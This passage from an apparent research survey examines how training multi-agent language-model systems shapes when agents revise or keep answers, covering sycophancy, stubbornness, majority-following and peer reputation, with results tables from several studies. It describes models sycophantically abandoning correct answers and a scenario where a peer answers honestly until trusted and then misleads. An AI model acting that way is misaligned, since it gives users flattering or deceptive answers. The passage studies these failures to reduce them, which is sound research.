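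| Three SDRL and two DAPO agents, all 4B | 54.0% | 56.9% |

The two groups with 3B agents started almost level, but SDRL agents gained twice as much from discussion. The all-4B group with three SDRL agents scored within a point of five SDRL agents (57.7%) and four points above five DAPO agents (52.9%). The votes don't show which agents changed their answers, so the DAPO agents may have benefited from reading clearer or more accurate solutions. All the models come from the Qwen family and were trained on the same questions, so they probably share some errors.

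Transfer from mathematics to other subjects was weaker. On four sets of questions about common sense, medicine and human preferences, models trained with frequency pairs averaged 73.8% after discussion, against 70.7% for DAPO. More than half of this 3.1-point lead was already present in the first answers. Two of the 3.1 points came from HH-RLHF, which asks which of two replies people preferred. The SDRL model scored 48.9% on that set after discussion, no better than chance. On the other three sets, the lead after discussion was 1.4 points with frequency pairs and 2.0 with random pairs.

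Liu and colleagues also had the agents summarise news articles and measured how much their wording overlapped with reference summaries. Each further turn of discussion lowered the overlap for both DAPO and SDRL models. Wording overlap is a crude measure of a summary, but these results show no sign that learning to choose between two mathematical solutions helps when no single answer is correct.

### Why discussion can still lower accuracy on MATH500

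MATH500 is the easiest of the four mathematics sets, and the 4-billion-parameter agents did worse on it after talking to one another. The accuracy of their vote fell from 86.9% to 83.1% with DAPO and from 87.0% to 85.9% with SDRL and frequency pairs. The 8-billion-parameter SDRL model gained only 0.2 percentage points.

For the smaller SDRL model, the fall is odd because the revision counts imply that the average agent became about one point more accurate. If so, the vote probably got worse because the agents became more alike. This is uncertain because the two measurements come from different numbers of runs, but it is what one would expect when agents are rewarded for their own answers and not for keeping the group's errors independent.

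In one example, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. In the first turn, one agent simplified it correctly but then found the coefficient of k, which was not part of the task, and gave 2 as its final answer. In later turns, other agents began their responses with the same invented question, and more of them reached the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues noticed that wrong responses tend to be much longer than correct ones, averaging 7,121 tokens in the first turn compared with 2,227. They suggest that a long wrong response sways the other agents by taking up so much of the shared prompt, especially on easy questions where the model had recalled the right answer without much reasoning. This explanation fits the example, but the averages only weakly support it. Harder questions produce both longer responses and more errors, so wrong responses would be longer even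 if length didn't influence the other agents.

In a version of the test where each agent read only some of the others' solutions, the loss on MATH500 shrank to 0.6 points for the DAPO model and 0.1 for the SDRL model. Across all four sets, the SDRL model reached 58.6%, slightly better than the 57.7% it reached when agents read every solution. Both of the suggested causes could explain this, since having fewer agents read each solution limits the spread of a long wrong one and also keeps the agents' answers more independent.

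### What the training pairs leave out

The training prompts explicitly tell the model to switch if the other agent is correct. The test prompts only tell agents to use the other opinions carefully as additional advice, so the improvement doesn't depend on repeating the instruction at test time. But training always combined the correctness reward with that instruction. No version was trained on a neutral prompt, so the experiments can't show whether the reward alone would teach the same behaviour.

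Both solutions in a training pair also come from the model itself. The other agent is therefore never reliably better or worse, so the model can't learn to follow or ignore it by default. But the model gets no practice in judging how far to trust a peer of different ability. It also learns nothing about mistakes that it always makes. If it misread the clause about the emeralds in all eight solutions, the program would discard the treasure-chest question, and no training pair would include a correct reading of the clause.

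A similar method gives some evidence about outside challengers. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B to answer a question, argue against their own answer whether or not it was correct, judge that argument, and answer again. Before training, both models gave in too easily. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen finished with the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the model was wrong and the challenger right, the figures were 84.1% and 93.2%.

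Training for solo accuracy improved the models' first answers, but they still gave up correct ones at nearly the same rate as before. Training on self-generated opposing arguments reduced this rate by 25.3 percentage points for Qwen and 36.1 for Gemma, averaged over eleven frontier models that took no part in the training. The reward discouraged stubbornness, which would also reduce this rate, by penalising the model as heavily for rejecting a correct challenge as for giving up a correct answer. Abbasloo and Cheng also rewarded the model for judging the challenge correctly, so their result doesn't show what a reward for correct answers alone would achieve. Removing the content of the opposing argument, along with the part of the reward that depended on it, eliminated between half and two thirds of the improvement. The rest apparently came from practice at answering twice, which is a reason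 to suspect that some of SDRL's improvement did too.

The wrong peer solutions in SDRL are failed attempts to be right, not attempts to mislead, so they may contain visible slips that a deliberately misleading solution would hide. But training on misleading material can make a model worse at using good material. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models step-by-step plans for solving a problem. On the AIME 2026 competition questions, good plans raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 13.3 points and bad ones lowered it by 20. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce correct solutions despite bad plans, using no good plans in training. Afterward, bad plans lowered its accuracy by only 6.7 points, but good plans also lowered it, by 3.3 points.

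Wang and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned model with a reward for correct answers, again using only bad plans. Good plans became useful again, adding 6.7 points, but the loss from bad plans rose back to 16.7 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so each of these changes amounts to a few answers. The reward changed little on a second task, online shopping. The model kept nearly all of its new resistance to bad plans, and good plans still helped it less than they had before fine-tuning.

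## Can training teach agents to ignore valid corrections?

Training can teach an agent to ignore valid corrections if the agent is right and its peers are wrong in nearly every disagreement it sees. Experiments with preference training and supervised fine-tuning have produced this effect. The evidence that rewarding an agent for its own correct answers does the same is much weaker.

### How one-sided disagreements reward stubbornness

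Suppose a training set contains 100 disagreements, and in each one either the agent or its peers are right. The table shows how many correct final answers three policies would produce, first if the agent is right in 90 of the disagreements and then if it is right in 50.

| Policy | Agent right in 90 | Agent right in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Never change | 90 | 50 |
| Always follow | 10 | 50 |
| Judge the arguments, 75% reliably | 75 | 75 |

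In the first case, an agent that never changes its answer earns 90% of the possible reward without reading anything its peers wrote. An agent that judges their arguments earns less, even though it judges them fairly well. It sides with its peers in 7.5 of the 10 disagreements where they are right, but also in 22.5 of the 90 where they are wrong, so it is mistaken three out of every four times it sides with them. Using its judgement earns more than ignoring it only if that judgement is right more than 90% of the time.

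When disagreements are balanced, an agent that judges each one earns 25 points more than an agent that follows either fixed rule. An agent that had learned from the first set never to change its answer would score 50 on the second set and reject all 50 valid corrections.

Even in the 90–10 case, an agent could earn more reward by accepting only the clearest corrections. But this is hard to learn with GRPO once the agent rarely switches. If it switches in 1% of its responses, a group of eight responses contains a switch on only about 8% of prompts. On average, that is fewer than one of the 10 prompts with a valid correction, where switching can raise the reward, and about seven of the other 90, where switching loses a point.

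A developer can create this imbalance by accident. If an agent is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and its peer is right half the time, with independent errors, the agent is right in nine of every ten disagreements. A peer of equal accuracy would give an even split. Liu and colleagues achieved this in self-debate by taking both solutions from the same model and shuffling their order. KAIROS created the opposite imbalance by filtering for questions the model initially got wrong.

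Training data for reducing sycophancy are often one-sided by design. In the training prompts of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the user always prefers a wrong answer. The tests measured how often the model picked the user's suggestion and how accurate it was when the user made no suggestion. A model that ignored every suggestion could do well on both. To keep the model from learning to always disagree, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes the user right in half of its training prompts.

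### Training only to resist, or only to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) includes an early comparison of one-sided and balanced training. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than a correctness reward. DPO shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

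The pairs came from discussions of trivia questions between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models first answered independently, then took turns. At each turn, the program gave the speaker several alternative instructions, such as to argue from logic, appeal to emotion, accept the other model's view or resist it. Each instruction produced a different reply, so the dialogue branched into a tree. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

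The program scored each reply by counting the correct answers in it and in every reply that followed from it. It then compared alternative replies at the same place in the dialogue and preferred the one with the higher score. For example, a wrong reply followed by two correct ones would score 2, and a correct reply followed by two wrong ones would score 1. The program would prefer the wrong reply, which could not happen if it scored each reply only on its own answer.

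A second model checked that the paired replies gave different answers. Ordinary dialogues produced more pairs that taught resistance than pairs that taught acceptance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the resistance pairs to balance the training data.

They trained three versions of each model and tested them in the middle of new dialogues. In half of the tests, the model's side had given a correct answer and the other agent argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's side had given a wrong answer and the other agent argued for the correct one.

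| Model | Training | Kept the correct answer | Accepted the correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| | Accept-only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| | Resist-only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Accept-only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
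| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Accept-only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made all three models reject most corrections. The two smaller models also kept more of their correct answers, but the largest did not, probably because some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Accept-only training increased acceptance only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced training gave the best overall result every time, and both Llama models got better at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections.

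Testing only for resistance would have missed the damage done by resist-only training. When an adversary argued logically for false answers, the untrained 70B model adopted them 60.8% of the time, the balanced version 22.7% and the resist-only version 15.1%. When the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the resist-only version's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but from a starting point of 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model. The balanced version scored about 73% before and after the challenge.

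Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what makes the balanced 8B model switch answers. They predicted its decisions with about 96% accuracy using only the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the alternative. Including how confident the two agents sounded barely improved the predictions. The model seems to have learned to compare how plausible the two answers are, which is a kind of judgement, though not necessarily one based on the quality of the argument.

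### Why the order of speaking mattered

The same researchers paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B one and varied which answered first. The model that answers first is also the first to read its partner's answer, so it has the first chance to change its own. The untrained 70B model improved the 8B model's accuracy when the 8B model went first, but the 70B model became less accurate when it went first and read the weaker model's answers.

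On trivia questions, this order effect lowered the untrained pair's accuracy by 82.1% of the difference between the two models' solo accuracies. The loss fell to 50.8% when the 70B model had accept-only training and to 17.8% when it had balanced training. Resist-only training made the 70B model less accurate than its 8B partner, and the 70B model consistently lowered its partner's accuracy.

The improvement carried over to yes-or-no questions about common sense. The untrained pair averaged 78.5% when the 8B model spoke first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. With a balanced 70B model, the averages were 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. Training did not raise the best average, but letting the 70B model speak first no longer lowered accuracy.

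### Resisting pressure and rejecting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, repeated this kind of comparison with newer models and distinguished more clearly between good and bad reasons to switch. In the pressure condition, the user suggests a wrong answer without giving a reason. In the evidence condition, the model receives a reference note that supports the correct answer. *Yielding* is the share of correct answers the model drops under pressure, and *updating* is the share of wrong answers it corrects after reading the note.

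The table shows how DPO changed these rates, in percentage points, for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One learned only to keep correct answers under pressure, and the other also learned to update on evidence.

| Question set | Yielding, pressure data only | Updating, pressure data only | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
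| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, one-sided training reduced updating more than it increased resistance, and adding the second kind of data removed that loss. On PopQA, though, the one-sided data improved both behaviours. One-sided training can therefore make a model stubborn, but it does not always do so.

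Ma and colleagues tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on all four sets. Training on pressure data alone reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 model-and-set combinations. In 9 of those 12, it also reduced updating in response to either a plain note or the same note presented as the user's own claim, though some of these losses were only a point or two. Training on both kinds of data failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. Three of these failures were with Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17.1% of the time before training and so had less room to improve.

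They suggest that yielding and updating are hard to separate because both use many of the same neurons. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating, depending on the model. Part of this overlap may arise because both measurements compare a prompt that contains a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so neurons that respond to any follow-up could appear in both groups.

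Even the balanced version of this training is easier than a discussion between agents, because the model could do well by learning to trust reference notes and distrust bare opinions. In a discussion, right and wrong peers often write in the same style, so the model can't tell from a message's form which one to follow.

### Do models trained with GRPO reject correct suggestions?

The most relevant test of a reward for correct answers is a small part of *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, SMART, rewards a correct final answer and rewards each reasoning step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

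The test for over-correction used 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The models then received a message in which a user gave the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. The table shows how often each model accepted the correction.

| Model | Prompt to think step by step, no training | Fine-tuning on anti-sycophancy data | GRPO | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 75.2% | 35.2% | 47.8% | 72.1% |
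| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | 27.4% | 35.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 79.6% |

Models fine-tuned to disagree with wrong users rejected more than half of the correct suggestions. The plain GRPO models accepted more, but 23 to 27 points less than the untrained models with the step-by-step prompt. GRPO also made the models better at keeping correct answers when challenged. When a user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, LLaMA2's accuracy rose from 12.4% before training to 36.6% after GRPO. Together, the two results suggest that the GRPO models, which were rewarded for the final outcome, became more stubborn.

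The comparison can't establish the cause because the test did not include the untrained models with an ordinary prompt. The step-by-step prompt is a poor substitute because it made LLaMA2 even more likely to abandon a correct answer, with accuracy falling to 8.1% when the user questioned it. Some of LLaMA2's high acceptance rate may therefore come from a general readiness to agree, and the models might have accepted fewer correct suggestions with an ordinary prompt.

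Beigi and colleagues also don't describe the GRPO baseline's training data. In SMART's training examples, users either questioned a correct answer or stated something false. If the GRPO models learned from the same examples, the user was always wrong, and rejecting every suggestion would have been a sensible policy. The result would then show the effect of one-sided data. But SMART did much better with apparently similar data, so how a method rewards or generates reasoning may matter too.

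### Paying directly for selective switching

A developer can also choose the rewards so that neither fixed rule earns anything. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) introduces such a reward for models that imitate students, which trainee teachers can use for practice. A realistic simulated student should correct its answer when the teacher addresses the misconception behind it, but not in response to just any criticism.

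If such a student answered 385 to the treasure-chest question, for instance, apt feedback would point to the misread clause about the emeralds. Unsuitable feedback would explain some other mistake, and generic feedback would merely say that the answer was wrong. The reward depends on the feedback and on whether the student then gives the correct answer:

| Feedback | Switches to the correct answer | Does not |
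|---|---|---|
| Addresses the student's misconception | +1 | −1 |
| Addresses a different misconception | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Only says the answer is wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, a student that always switches and one that never switches both average a reward of zero. A student that makes the right decision 75% of the time averages +0.33. The average reward is proportional to what Do and colleagues call the selective flip score, which is the rate of switching after apt feedback minus the average rate after the other two kinds.

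Before training, models switched almost regardless of the feedback. When prompted to consider whether the feedback was relevant, Qwen3-4B switched on one set of arithmetic problems 94% of the time after apt feedback, 92% after unsuitable feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Fine-tuning on examples of selective behaviour raised its score by 0.555. Further training with GRPO and the new reward improved the score again. In three of four combinations of model and dataset, this further training increased switching after apt feedback without increasing it after unsuitable feedback. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B also switched more after unsuitable feedback.

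The balance may be less exact in training than in the table. Under the standard GRPO formula, which rescales the rewards in each group, ±1 and ±0.5 produce the same advantages. If Do and colleagues used that formula, two of every three prompts would each discourage switching as strongly as the third encouraged it. A model that couldn't tell the kinds of feedback apart would then learn not to switch. To keep the balance, a developer could make apt feedback twice as common as each of the other kinds.

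This reward suits simulated students but not agents meant to answer correctly. It gives half a point for keeping a wrong answer and takes away half a point if the student finds its own mistake after poor feedback. An agent in a discussion should correct a mistake whenever it finds one, even if its peer's criticism was unsound.

A reward in *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) is tied more closely to correctness. Each agent decides whether to keep or cut its connection to a peer. An agent gains 2*a* points for changing a wrong answer to a right one and loses 2*a* for the reverse, where *a* sets the reward's scale. An agent that is already right gains *a* points for cutting the connection. This rewards both useful revision and resistance, but an agent that is usually right could still gain by cutting every connection, much as an agent could gain by never changing its answer in the 90–10 example.

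### Does a reward for correctness cause stubbornness by itself?

The closest evidence comes from models that answer without peers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers given in a single attempt. They then gave it five attempts at each problem and told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of cases where all five attempts failed, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Existing models showed a similar pattern. One with 32 billion parameters gave a new answer on 78.0% of attempts before training with DAPO and on 65.7% afterwards.

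This failure to revise follows training with a correctness reward, but it may have little to do with how the model treats feedback. Training for correct answers often concentrates a model's probability on a single answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers will repeat its first answer half the time, while one that puts 95% on a single answer will repeat itself about 90% of the time. The instruction to try again also gives the model no alternative answer and no argument to check.

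The same kind of reward worked better when training included several attempts. It improved accuracy over multiple attempts by up to 14%, which suggests that the earlier problem was partly a lack of practice at revising. But this training favored revising. The program asked for another attempt only when the answer was wrong, so keeping an answer never earned a reward. A test of whether the trained model revises selectively would also have to tell it to try again after correct answers.

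Some evidence suggests that single-attempt training doesn't always make later attempts worse. In *RLEF* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write programs in one attempt also solved more problems when it could revise its programs after seeing test results. The improvement may have come from better first attempts, so it doesn't show that the model got better at using feedback.

A model can also reject more corrections because it has become more confident in its answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 base and further-trained models and found that later training changes how firmly a model holds its answer far more than how strongly a user's claim moves it. Suppose a message lowers the log-odds of a model's current answer by 2. A model that starts at +1 (73% sure) ends at −1 and switches, while a model that starts at +3 (95%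 sure) ends at +1 and keeps its answer. The more confident model may still be wrong, so its confidence can do the same harm as stubbornness, but the remedy would be better calibration rather than more attention to peers.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off between dropping correct answers and correcting wrong ones also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. Comparisons of models before and after training should therefore use the same limit on response length.

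None of these experiments shows that an individual-correctness reward by itself causes stubbornness. SMART's GRPO baseline comes closest to showing this, but its training data may have been one-sided. The results from training with peers suggest the opposite, since utility rose in KAIROS and useful revisions became more common after self-debate.

A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same reward and questions, changing only how often the peers are right when they disagree with the agent: 10% of the time for one copy and 50% for the other. Both copies would then be tested on the same first answers and peer messages. If only the first copy rejected valid corrections, the cause would be the training data. If both rejected them more often than the untrained model did, without having become more confident in their answers, the reward itself would be the more likely cause.

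## What do agents rely on when they cannot check a peer's argument?

When an agent can neither solve a question nor check a peer's argument, it can earn a reward for a correct answer only by using indirect signs of who is right. It can count how many peers agree, look at how often each was right before, or go by how sure each one sounds. Following these signs makes sense while they predict the truth, as with the two independent peers in the earlier two-option example. But an agent that learned to trust a sign in training may keep trusting it after the peers change or someone fakes the sign.

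A strong enough sign should even outweigh the agent's own judgement. Suppose a question has two options, a peer has been right on 90% of earlier questions, and the agent can tell a sound argument from a faulty one 75% of the time. If the peer's argument looks faulty, the record gives odds of 9 to 1 that the peer is right, and the agent's judgement gives odds of 3 to 1 that it is wrong. The combined odds are 3 to 1 that the peer is right, so an agent rewarded for being right should adopt the peer's answer even though the argument looks faulty. If the peer's accuracy then drops to 50%, an agent that keeps doing this will be wrong in three out of four cases where the argument looks faulty.

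Models abandon their answers more often when they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question from seven models and counted a model as certain if all its answers to a question were the same. The model then chose one of four options, and a user suggested a fifth, which was always wrong. On economics questions, models switched to the suggestion 10.1% of the time when certain and 37.6% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%, so models also abandoned many answers they had seemed sure of. Some of the extra switching would not lower a correctness reward, because an uncertain model's first choice is more likely to be wrong already.

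### Learning which peers have been right

KAIROS varied how often peers had agreed with the model in the past, which is little evidence of whether those peers were right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a history of five earlier questions with every peer's answer to each, but not the correct answers, so the agent has to work out for itself who was right.

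They first tested whether a reward for correct answers is enough to make a model use this history. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models with GRPO alongside two peers, one always right and one always wrong. They then changed the peers' behaviour on the current question only. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training.

| Peers on the current question | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with reasoning |
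|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Reliable and unreliable peers swap roles | 62.2% | 81.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

Swapping the roles made little difference when the model could read the peers' reasoning, so it was mostly judging the two current responses and ignoring the history. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply, although the same model trained without peers scored 64.9% on the mathematics questions and 63.5% on the programming ones. In training, one of the two peers always had the correct answer, so the model never had to reject both. Zhou and colleagues don't report how untrained models did with two wrong peers, so the training may not have caused all of the model's dependence on peers. The test was also small, since the mathematics scores are all multiples of 1/37.

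Epistemic Context Learning (ECL) makes the model use the history by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' responses, and gives its answer. In one version, the model earns a reward only for a correct final answer. In the other, it must also name the most reliable peer in the first stage, and it earns a separate reward for naming the right one.

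When Qwen2.5-3B saw its peers' answers but not their reasoning, the first version raised its mathematics score from 73.0% to 75.7%, and the second raised it to 81.1%. The reward for naming a peer worked only when training was split into separate stages. When Zhou and colleagues added it to ordinary one-stage training, accuracy fell to 62.2%. They found that the model was guessing the reliable peer from the current responses instead of the history.

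The main tests used four peers and two harder question sets, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level science set GPQA. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B and gave larger models only the two-stage prompts. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. All four had instructions to present their answer as the obvious truth, so a confident tone did not indicate which peer was right.

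The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when peers gave only their answers and the model had to name the most reliable peer. The last column covers cases where that peer was wrong and a peer with a bad record was right.

| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | With a peer profile | With a profile, trusted peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
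| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Profiles helped every model in the table, but the gains did not always come from training. Qwen3-4B scored 84.4% with the two-stage prompt before training, slightly higher than after it. For Qwen3-8B, training raised the score from 70.0% to 83.3%. The test sets were small (90 questions for MMLU-Pro and 40 for GPQA), so differences of a few points mean little.

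Gains were usually smaller when the peers were four ordinary models trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing over its solo score, probably because the strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash.

The method also depends on the agent's ability to judge past answers. After training, the two Qwen models named the reliable peer 97% and 87% of the time on MMLU-Pro, but only 53% and 40% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Agents therefore have the most trouble judging a track record when the past questions are as hard as the current one. When Qwen3-8B named the reliable peer on GPQA, it answered 75.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% when it named the wrong one. The histories came from randomly chosen past questions, so the current questions should have been about equally hard in both cases.

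Five questions are enough to identify a peer that is always right among peers that are always wrong. Luck matters much more with more realistic peers. A peer that is right 60% of the time has an 8% chance of answering all five correctly, and the chance that at least one of four such peers does so is 28%.

### When a trusted peer turns wrong

When the trusted peer was wrong, all five models in the table did worse than they had alone. Gemini 3 Flash lost the most, and its score fell further, to 46.7%, when it had a free-form profile instead of a named peer. The drop confirms that the models were using the profiles and shows how much damage a peer could do by answering honestly until they trusted it and then misleading them.

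Profiles also hurt accuracy when every peer was wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% alone. With four wrong peers, it scored 72.5% if it had no history and 35.0% if it had named a trusted peer. When Zhou and colleagues showed it its own separate reasoning about the question alongside the peers' answers, its score recovered to 55.0%. The same addition raised DeepSeek V3.2 from 45.0% to 65.0%. So having their own answer to compare with the peers' helped both models, though they still did worse than they had alone.

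Even with an accurate profile of a peer, an agent has to decide how much protection against errors to buy. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios that specified how a partner's reliability worked and what checks and errors cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each step. They also compared the models' choices across 36 pairs of histories. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice between the two histories in every pair, but it made the best choice for both histories in only 86.1% of pairs. For example, after a partner had succeeded, it bought a safeguard that was no longer worth the cost, and after a failure it bought an even stronger one than it needed. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0% of the time, so these mistakes are not inevitable in current models. A test that only checks whether an agent reacts to a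 peer's record would miss these mistakes.

### Learning when the majority is wrong

Agreement among peers is easier to observe than a track record, but following the majority leads to a wrong answer whenever the correct one is in the minority. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one, rewarding only a correct final answer. The eight solutions came from an unchanged copy of the same model.

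Averaged over four sets of competition problems, a single solution was right 33.0% of the time and a majority vote 42.4%. When the model combined the solutions, it scored 41.5% before training and 46.5% afterwards. It also beat the vote when the solutions came from Qwen3-8B, a larger model that is much better at these problems (68.9% against 65.3%). A model can therefore learn to use solutions it probably couldn't have produced itself.

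The result depended heavily on the training mix. Zhao and colleagues called a set of eight solutions "hard" if its most common answer was wrong and "easy" if it was right. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows average accuracy on the same four sets of problems.

| Easy sets for every 100 hard ones | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 45.7% |
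| 10 | 46.4% |
| 20 | 45.9% |
| 50 | 46.5% |
| 270 (all available) | 43.0% |

Training on hard sets alone achieved almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct responses, and therefore rewards, were too rare. The model may also have learned to avoid the majority answer because following it never earned a reward. Similarly, the KAIROS models may have learned to distrust their first answers when they trained only on questions they had got wrong. With all the easy sets included, the most common answer was right in 73% of training examples, and copying it earned most of the reward.

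Surprisingly, five easy sets per hundred hard ones were nearly enough. This may be because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all correct. An easy set therefore has little effect until the model starts getting it wrong, and then training on it pushes the model back towards the majority's answer.

These figures are overall accuracies. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often each version recovered a correct minority answer, so a balanced mix may have improved recovery, protected correct majorities, or both. They report that the trained model's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer appeared only a few times among the eight solutions, and disappeared when most solutions agreed. Better recovery could explain this pattern, but so could new correct answers that were in none of the eight solutions, which the model sometimes wrote.

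*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests a method that examines the evidence separating competing answers. On grade-school problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method recovered the correct answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for an ordinary model acting as judge. It was also right on 97.3% of problems where the majority was correct, so it did not recover more minority answers by distrusting majorities in general.

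*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on solo questions can make a model worse at combining solutions than it was before training, and proposes mixing solo prompts with prompts that contain several solutions. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on both tasks, and it averaged 45.7% when combining solutions, close to the specialised version's 46.5%.

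Unlike an agent in a discussion, a combiner has no earlier answer of its own to defend. It can choose badly among the eight solutions, but it can't make a harmful revision or stubbornly keep its first answer. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore show that a correctness reward can improve how a model uses several solutions, but not that the model would give up its own answer at the right time.

### What happens inside a model that changes its answer

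In a discussion, agents give more weight to a response when it is labelled as their own. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, swapped the labels on an agent's previous response and a peer's, leaving the text of both unchanged. The "own" label raised the log-odds of an answer by 0.75 in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 in Gemma-4-E4B, which multiplies the odds by about two to four. Changing the position of the response in the prompt made almost no difference. The study tested only models as released, not agents trained for discussion, so its findings describe the starting point for such training.

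These models also respond to a peer's reputation when the prompt states it. Describing a peer as having a strong record instead of a poor one raised the log-odds of its answer by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model. Calling it a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public raised them by 0.01 to 0.79. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models largely ignored history, because those models had to work out the record for themselves. Models can use a stated record more easily, but whoever supplies it can also easily fake it.

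To find out when an agent changes its mind, Batra and colleagues made it answer right after it read its peers' responses, before it could write any reasoning. They looked only at cases where the agent went on to change its answer.

| Model | Forced answer matches the later change, after reading peers | Forced answer matches the later change, reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
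| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of the cases where an agent changed its answer, it was already leaning towards the new one before it wrote a justification. The written reasoning may explain a choice the agent had already made, so a careful-looking critique is weak evidence that the agent checked anything. Reasoning could still matter in the other cases, and an answer forced before the reasoning can match the final one by chance when there are few options. Running the same test before and after training with a correctness reward would help show whether agents learn from the reward to decide by working through the arguments.

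The peers' reasoning did have its own influence. In Qwen3.5-9B, a message containing only a peer's answer shifted the log-odds towards that answer by 0.59, and one containing only the reasoning shifted them by 1.31. But the "reasoning only" message omitted only the final answer line, and a worked solution often reveals its answer earlier, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the argument itself.

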